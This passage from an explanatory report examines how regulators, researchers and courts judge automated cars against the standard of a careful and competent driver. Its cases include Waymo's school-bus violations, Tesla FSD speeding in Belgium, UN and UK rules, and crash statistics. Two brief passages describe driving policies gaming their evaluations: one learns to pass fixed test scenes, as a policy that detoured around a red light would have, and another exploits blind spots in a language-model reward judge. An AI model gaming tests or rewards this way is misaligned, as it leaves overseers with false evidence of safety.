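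Cautious automated cars can also change how people drive around them. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 recorded scenes from Waymo's public dataset for cases where a human driver changed lanes directly in front of another vehicle. They found 706 lane changes in front of a Waymo and 3,172 in front of another human-driven vehicle.

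| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The typical gap was therefore about 2 metres shorter in front of a Waymo. The difference was almost as large when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases in which the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. They suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car that they know will give way, or may have recognised that it brakes reliably and that a shorter gap in front of it is less dangerous. They also cite an argument from game theory that if automated cars always yield, the best choice for everyone else is to take the gap, which gives Waymo another reason to make its cars yield less readily.

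The evidence that drivers take greater risks when they cut in front of a Waymo is weaker than the evidence that they leave smaller gaps. The shortest gaps, under 5 metres, were less common in front of a Waymo. The cars cutting in were typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo behind them, by Alhuraish and colleagues' definition. The researchers treat this higher speed as a sign of danger, but it widens the gap unless the driver then brakes. If the shorter gaps often led to crashes, Waymo's cars should run into the vehicles ahead fairly often, but Teoh and colleagues found that they do so far less than human drivers.

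Waymo first released the dataset in 2021, so the study mostly describes how people treated the older, more cautious cars. Repeating the study with recent recordings would show whether drivers leave more room for assertive cars.

People also follow automated cars more closely than they follow cars driven by other people. *Beyond behavioural change* tested three explanations for this using recordings of Lyft's automated cars. It found that all three contributed, and that uniform, steady driving is important for reliably shorter following distances. Following a steady car more closely is not necessarily reckless, because the driver behind has less cause to brake suddenly.

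### Passing stopped school buses

In Texas, a driver approaching a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm must stop and wait until the signals end. Waymo's cars have repeatedly broken this rule, even though it is about as precise as the rule for a red light.

In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus that was letting children off. It drove around the front of the bus and along its other side, passing close to the children and the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. In one of the cases recorded in Austin, Texas, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

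In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer uses to notify NHTSA of a defect, Waymo explained why some of its cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. The cars have features that keep them from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After a car had stopped, the software calculated that the car might be in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the way.

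A qualitative rule had therefore overridden a precise one. Drivers should avoid impeding a school bus that is trying to move, but that duty does not apply while the bus is stationary and children are getting on or off. A rulebook of the kind Censi and colleagues proposed would rank staying stopped for the bus's signals higher. Waymo's remedy made essentially this change, so avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying stopped.

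The features were not new, but the fault appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. If software predicts that a stopped bus is about to pull out, for example, a car in front of it becomes an obstruction, but not if the software predicts that the bus will stay. An update to the predictions can therefore change which rule the car follows, even if the rules stay the same. The recall report does not say whether Waymo trained either part by reinforcement learning.

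Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The recall, which the company filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. The company had found 12 police citations but no collisions connected with the fault.

The violations continued. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students on the other side of the road. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, most of them while the Waymo was still waiting.

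In this case the car sent the question to a person, who answered it wrongly. A hard constraint that kept the car stationary while the signals were active would also have failed if it had relied on the same answer. The software could instead have kept the car stopped whenever it was unsure, but then a car might block a road behind an ordinary parked bus.

Neither case shows much about how well the cars judge gaps or negotiate with other drivers. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman thinks one would expect a system trained end to end to have trouble with rare situations that have their own rules, since a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. He adds that nobody outside the investigation yet knows whether this kind of trouble was a cause of the incidents.

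The cases show a weakness in judging safety by total mileage. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the faulty release. Koopman argues that if the failures were new, the earlier miles were driven by different software and could not be used to predict how the new version would behave around school buses. According to the recall report, this fault was new.

Waymo and its critics also disagree about how its cars compare with human drivers. By mid-January the Austin school district had counted about two dozen violations. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Koopman cites a back-of-the-envelope analysis suggesting that Waymo's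 cars violate the rule perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Both claims could be true, since one is about safety and the other about violations, but published data does not support either well. The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and Waymo refused.

Differences in detection make the comparison harder. Austin's buses have cameras that record vehicles passing them, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car. Koopman also notes that only about 2% of the human drivers caught by Austin's cameras are caught again. Cars in a fleet that share the same software can all repeat a mistake until the company corrects it.

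Another Waymo passed a stopped Austin school bus on 25 March, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked, Claims Journal reported. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated all the cars. The company says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

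### Tesla's supervised system in Brussels

Tests of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in Belgium showed a similar contrast between qualitative and precise rules. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. A Brussels group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists tested it and published the results on 24 September in johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026). *Tesla FSD zu schnell in Tempo 30* (Schock, 2026) reports that the testers drove about 400 km over three days in July, mostly on low-speed roads.

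The system exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h sections tested, and its average speed in those sections was 44 km/h. It also exceeded the 20 km/h limit in 42% of the residential-zone cases examined. However, it generally drove carefully and courteously around pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way to them appropriately.

Courteous driving offsets little of the danger from the extra speed. Suppose a child steps out 15 metres ahead, and the car starts braking one second later at 6 metres per second squared. From 30 km/h, it stops after about 14 metres. From 44 km/h, it is still travelling at about 39 km/h when it reaches the child. According to World Health Organization figures cited by johanna.be, a pedestrian's risk of death in a collision is nearly six times as high at 44 km/h as at 30 km/h.

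The car may have been speeding because it had the wrong limit. In many sections it recognised the 30 km/h sign but then displayed a limit of 50. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the car showed the wrong limit in 90% of the zones. An average of 44 km/h would be unremarkable on a street with a limit of 50. The car could also have been following local custom, since many human drivers exceed 30 km/h limits, but the wrong limit is a simpler explanation. The mistake also makes supervision less effective, because a driver who relies on the display has no reason to slow the car down.

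On Belgian cycle streets, cars may not overtake cyclists and the speed limit is 30 km/h. The system did not show the correct limit on any of the six streets the testers drove on. It repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, and the driver had to stop it several times.

These results resemble the pattern in self-play, where policies learned to avoid people but not what a stop line means, although this doesn't show how Tesla trained the system. Hitting a cyclist is dangerous everywhere. Overtaking one with plenty of room is normal on most streets, but a sign makes it illegal on a cycle street. A system that recognises the cyclist but not the type of street could therefore leave plenty of room and still break the law.

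The testers chose streets where speeding matters most to pedestrians and cyclists, so the 55% does not describe the system's driving in general. The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that granted the system's provisional European approval, conducted more than 1,000 test runs of its own, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. The group sent its findings to the RDW and the Flemish transport minister on 7 September and asked them to reconsider their approvals. By mid-November, around a dozen European countries had provisionally approved the system, and Tesla had agreed to call it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, Landymore reported.

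### US investigations of traffic violations

In the United States, NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by the same Tesla system on 7 October 2025. The investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. The agency had 58 reports of violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In some, the car had driven through a red light or moved into a lane against the direction of traffic. NHTSA told Tesla in a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), that it would assess how well the system detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings.

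The reports came from vehicle owners, crash notifications and the media, so they can't provide a violation rate. They probably miss many errors that drivers corrected in time, and may include some that an attentive driver should have prevented.

NHTSA is deciding whether to investigate a complaint that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The person who filed the complaint supplied three links to video footage.

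All of these alleged violations concern precise rules, but NHTSA is also investigating a less precise matter, the caution of a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the investigation opened on 28 January. According to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, the agency is examining whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" so close to a school, which a car can fail to do even when it keeps to the speed limit.

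## Testing a policy against the standard of a careful driver

Sisask and colleagues want their policy to give way at stop lines, but they "have yet to come up with a general algorithm" for deciding whether a car has done so. Without one, they can't reward giving way in training or test for it automatically. They judged their test scenes by hand, which took so much effort that they examined only one of their two models.

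Precise rules allow automatic scoring, but the score depends on how a programmer defined each violation. In the CARLA simulator, this model collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy did. But on one benchmark, its overall driving score was 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's. Unfinished routes explain part of the gap, but most of the recorded violations involved red lights and stop signs. Many of those occurred because the simulator's definitions differed from the ones used in training.

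Courts judge human drivers by asking what a careful driver would have done, rather than by using an algorithm. Lawmakers are now applying the same standard to automated cars.

### The careful driver in British and UN rules

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers in Britain. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* extends it to automated cars. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" with nobody monitoring it. "Safely" means to "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" means with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", so both definitions depend on a judgement of what is acceptable. A vehicle can pass the test with a low risk of infractions, but a single infraction gives the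 Secretary of State grounds to suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

A statement of safety principles has to define "safely". The Act requires the Secretary of State to frame it so that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that British roads become safer than they would be without them. The government published a draft in its June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation ran until 9 September, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses approve the statement.

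Under the draft's ten principles, cars should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards "proactively", behave in "a predictable manner" and be considerate around people such as pedestrians and cyclists. Most of these are qualitative rules too. None of them covers holding up traffic, although the Highway Code does. Under the last principle, any human data that developers use should sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. Recordings of typical drivers, who speed and roll through stops, would not meet that description.

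Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard than "careful and competent". The government rejected this partly because nobody had defined a higher standard and the behaviours people suggested for it were often the same as those expected of a careful and competent driver. One respondent warned that overcautious automated cars could provoke humans to drive aggressively.

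*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers the narrower task of keeping a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. The system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it must show "anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users, such as cars cutting in. It must also obey the traffic rules of the country it is in.

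A broader UN regulation on automated driving is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it will take effect in January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. The regulation requires automated systems to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but only "as a general concept". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which each manufacturer explains how it determines and applies this concept. A manufacturer can compare its system with a model driver, assess particular behaviours, or combine the two, and the guidance does not presume that any of these approaches is better.

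According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation also relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in use and safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough). The United States belongs to a separate agreement with a parallel text. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in that agreement would start its own process to adopt the text, but could decline to adopt it if it gave notice of the reason.

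Unlike the ten British principles, the UN draft explicitly addresses the "unreasonable disruption" of traffic. A British proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), states that a car may join from a slip road even if others have to adapt their speed, which it describes as normal interaction. The summary gives no figure for how much adaptation is too much.

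### Traffic violations without a driver

California has changed the law that prevented police in San Bruno from ticketing a driverless Waymo for an illegal U-turn. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an apparent violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The state can suspend or revoke a company's permit for repeated or severe violations, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. It can also limit a fleet's size, speed, location or operation in bad weather.

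A notice doesn't require anyone to define a qualitative rule in advance. An officer who sees a queue behind a slow automated car can judge the situation on the spot, as the officer in Mountain View did in 2015. But officers see only a small fraction of a fleet's driving, and two officers may judge the same queue differently.

The same regulations set deadlines for part of the vague duty not to get in the way of emergency services. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. If local officials close an area during an emergency, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. It must also give first responders access to manual controls and annually update its plan for working with them.

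Deadlines work well here because they apply to the company's response, not to a negotiation between drivers. The car still has to understand instructions from an officer in the road. Proposed UN guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), calls for strategies to detect and follow instructions such as pulling over or giving way, but lets manufacturers use remote staff for this.

### Crash rates and rare harms

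Comparing crash rates avoids the need to define careful driving. The British consultation cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million miles without a human driver, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than with human drivers. But the human drivers in the comparison include those who are drunk or distracted, so a car could crash less often than the average human driver and still fall short of the standard of a careful and competent driver.

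Deaths are so rare that even this distance reveals little about them. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate, and a manufacturer wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse. If the cars' true rate is λ deaths per mile, the probability of driving *m* miles without a death is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λm)

Cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would be expected to cause about three deaths in 300 million miles, and would have a 5% chance of causing none. The manufacturer therefore needs 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are less deadly than human drivers. At Waymo's October 2025 pace of two million miles a week, that would take almost three years. One death raises the requirement to about 474 million miles. Over 56.7 million miles, cars that only match the human rate would have a 57% chance of causing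 no deaths.

Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes much longer. If its true death rate is 20% below the human rate, the manufacturer must drive it about 5.4 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing this with the same confidence. All these figures assume that no software update changes the cars' behaviour during those miles, as one did before Waymo's school-bus recall.

The British government rejected a numerical target for similar reasons. Early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, and the figures would only be available after the decision on whether to authorise a vehicle. Crash rates also leave out much of what qualitative rules protect. For example, a car that repeatedly forces its way into queues can have a low crash rate if the drivers behind it always brake in time.

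### Computing what a careful driver would have avoided

Regulation 157 includes two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver, as guidance on which collisions are preventable. Testers put the automated car and a model driver through the same simulated situation. If the model avoids the collision, the automated car should too.

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) checked both models against 38 near-crashes in which another car cut in abruptly, recorded in the cars of American volunteers. They removed the human driver's reaction from each event and let the models respond instead.

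| | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a cut-in | When the other car strays more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | When the other car's position and movement suggest a risk |
| Starts braking | After 1.15 seconds, if a collision is less than 2 seconds away | Gently at first, in proportion to the risk |
| Hardest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Compared with the human drivers | Usually later, with crashes in 3 of the 38 events | Usually much earlier |

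Olleja and colleagues conclude that the threshold model is not as competent as the driver it represents, while the fuzzy model seems overly careful. The comparison is demanding because all 38 human drivers avoided a crash. Excluding crashes probably matters little, since only three of the 685 original events were crashes. But the 38 cases cover only one kind of conflict and exclude drivers who steered away or were distracted.

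The numbers chosen for the model determine which crashes count against a manufacturer. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 metres per second when a car doing 15 starts to move into its lane. In the same position, the threshold model would get 11.5 metres closer before braking and another 9.5 metres closer while slowing to the other car's speed, so it would avoid a collision if the initial gap was more than 21 metres. A crash from a gap of 18 metres therefore counts as unpreventable. If the model reacted half a second sooner, it would need only 16 metres, and the same crash would count as preventable. The regulation does not explain how its drafters chose the reaction time.

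Researchers have also tried to replace this sharp boundary with a probability. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses simulations to estimate the probability that a skilled and attentive driver could not avoid a given collision. The estimate depends on how the driver is modeled, and the paper leaves checking the driver model to future work.

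Both models in Regulation 157 can only brake, and they do so only in response to physical signs of danger. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a version of the fuzzy model that does not brake for a car in the next lane unless that car is ahead and already moving sideways towards the model's car. A careful human might slow down earlier, on seeing that the other car is stuck behind a lorry and likely to pull out. Neither model can be used to judge whether an automated car changed lanes considerately.

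### Scenario tests

Scenario tests can cover a wider range of conduct, but someone has to think of the scenarios and decide what counts as passing. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance*, Chinese researchers have developed a method with 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria. The method combines simulation with tests on closed sites and real roads.

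Each scene has to reduce traffic to a few numbers, such as a gap and two speeds. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) used four model drivers, including the two above and one based on RSS, to show that how much the choice of numbers matters depends on the system being tested. For example, a scene may leave out how a car drifted within its lane before cutting in. This doesn't affect a system that reacts only once the car crosses the line, but it removes the clue that a system that responds to drifting would have used.

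If developers train on the same fixed set of scenes that the authority uses, a policy can also learn to pass them without learning to drive carefully elsewhere. The Tartu policy's detour around the red light would have passed any test that checked only whether the car crossed the line. Authorities can keep some scenes secret and vary the behaviour of the other drivers, but they still need a judge for scenes where the right conduct is a matter of opinion.

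### Human examiners and language models

The simplest way to test a policy against this standard is to have a driving examiner judge it. Britain's driving standards and vehicle certification agencies have adapted the examiners' assessment framework for automated cars and intend to use it first in commercial pilot schemes. The RDW in the Netherlands is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems. The RDW defines a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners.

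An examiner can recognise a considerate merge without a formula, but will probably miss rare faults. If a car makes a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles on average, there is about a 90% chance that it won't make one during a 100-mile test.

Having panels of people rate recorded drives can cover more situations and lets several people judge the same one. The raters should not know whether a drive ended in a crash, because a bad outcome makes earlier decisions look worse. Mixing in human drives, without telling the raters which are which, would show whether they hold automated cars to a different standard. As in preference learning, raters can judge only what the recording shows.

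Disagreement between raters is also informative. If 60 of 100 raters consider a merge acceptable, averaging their answers hides a dispute about what the rule requires. Raters' opinions may also conflict with the law, for example if most of them accept a rolling stop. Developers therefore have to decide whether to ask raters what they would prefer, what most drivers do, or what the law requires.

Language models could judge millions of drives from video or written descriptions and give a reason for each judgment. But when few drives are careless, even a small error rate can make most of the flags wrong. Suppose 100 drives out of 10,000 are careless, and the model judges 95% of careless drives and 95% of careful ones correctly. It flags 95 careless drives but also 495 careful ones, so only 16% of the flagged drives are careless. Such a model is useful for choosing which drives people should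 review, but too unreliable to decide by itself whether a car drove carelessly.

A model's errors are also likely to be systematic. If it misses pedestrians in the dark, judging more drives will not average out the mistake. This is more dangerous when the same model supplies the reward in training, as in Dagda and colleagues' experiment with the Highway Code, because the policy can then learn to exploit whatever the model misses. Testers can look for such weaknesses by editing a drive, such as halving the gap in a merge, and checking whether the verdict changes. They would still need human verdicts to decide which answer is right.

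### Negligence or rules rewritten for machines

Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen propose judging automated cars by the standard courts already apply to human drivers. When an automated car causes harm, a court would ask whether a human who drove the same way in the same situation would have been negligent. If so, the manufacturer would be liable. The court would compare the car's driving with that of an attentive, unimpaired driver, case by case, and would not have to examine the software for a defect.

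This standard doesn't require an algorithm for yielding, because judges and juries can decide whether a car gave way without a general definition. Nor does a good average safety record excuse careless driving in an individual case. Koopman and Widen are concerned that automated cars could reduce total harm while shifting some of it onto vulnerable groups. If a fleet halved deaths among car passengers but drove carelessly around cyclists, an injured cyclist could still win a claim.

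However, a negligence claim needs an injury or other loss. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone has broken the law but left nobody to compensate, so regulators, and police through notices, have to deal with such cases. Courts also rule long after developers have chosen the reward, and Prakken found too few consistent Dutch cases to guide a moving car. It is also unclear what to expect of a machine that sees better and reacts faster than a person. A crash that no careful human could have avoided would not count as negligent, even if the car could easily have avoided it.

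The opposing view is that vague rules should be rewritten for machines before the cars drive. Developers would then know what to train for, and every manufacturer would face the same test. Prakken's compliance policy, agreed between industry and government, is a modest version of this approach, and RSS is a more mathematical one.

Rules for approving automated vehicles can differ greatly from rules for driving on the road. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, set parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for assessing a manufacturer's safety concept. Germany's road traffic regulations begin with a duty of constant care and mutual consideration, and forbid drivers to obstruct others more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. A car could pass every approval scenario and still hold up traffic, leaving a German court to decide whether the obstruction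 was unavoidable.

Regulation 157 shows the risk of rewriting a standard of care as numbers. Experts quantified "competent and careful" for one of the simplest conflicts on the road, yet the two resulting driver models behave very differently from each other and from real people. Yielding to a hesitant pedestrian would be harder to specify. However, Olleja and colleagues could find these faults only because the models are published in the regulation.

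The disagreement is partly about who should bear the risk. With rewritten rules, a manufacturer that meets the threshold can expect approval, and the public bears the risk that the threshold is wrong. Under negligence, the manufacturer bears the risk that a court will later disagree with its choices. Both standards can apply at once, as they do to human drivers, who can keep to the speed limit and still be negligent.

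### Learning why a policy acted as it did

The British Act lets the government require information to investigate "whether, how or why" an automated vehicle committed an infraction. "Why" is the hardest to answer for a learned policy, because its reasons are not written down anywhere. The draft safety principles leave out explainability, which the government thinks other parts of the regulatory framework can handle better.

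Not all the records that regulations require were designed to test a policy against the standard of a careful driver. Under Regulation 157, the data storage system must mainly show how control passed between the system and the human driver. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a recorder to capture the status and operation of the car's sensors for 30 seconds before a collision. The recording can reveal a sensor fault, but an illegal U-turn without a collision would not trigger the recorder. UN News (2026) reports that the new UN regulation would require cars to store safety-relevant data for oversight. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would make the data retrievable through a publicly available standard.

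An investigator with the right records can put the same policy back in the same situation, which is impossible with a human driver. The records must contain the exact software version and all of the policy's inputs, including any settings such as reward weights. The Tartu model that Sisask and colleagues examined uses only input from the current moment. Their other model has a memory, so an investigator would also need its earlier inputs or the stored contents of that memory.

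If the replay reproduces the original action, the investigator can change one input at a time, as Sisask and colleagues did when they hid the stop lines from their policy. After a real incident, an investigator could remove a pedestrian from the input, or move the pedestrian a metre closer to the kerb, and see when the car starts to slow down. This shows what the policy responds to, but not whether the developers knew about the problem or should have found it. To determine that, an investigator needs the reward, the training scenes and the company's test results.

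Some policies, such as the one by Dagda and colleagues, also produce a written explanation with each action. The explanation may sound reasonable without describing what caused the action. If the explanation is that the car slowed for a wet road, an investigator can replay the scene with a dry road. If the car slows just as much, the wet road was not the reason.

Koopman and Widen's approach needs less of this information. The paths of the car and the people around it may be enough to decide whether a careful driver would have acted differently. But a finding of negligence does not establish what in the software caused the mistake, or whether the rest of the fleet will repeat it.
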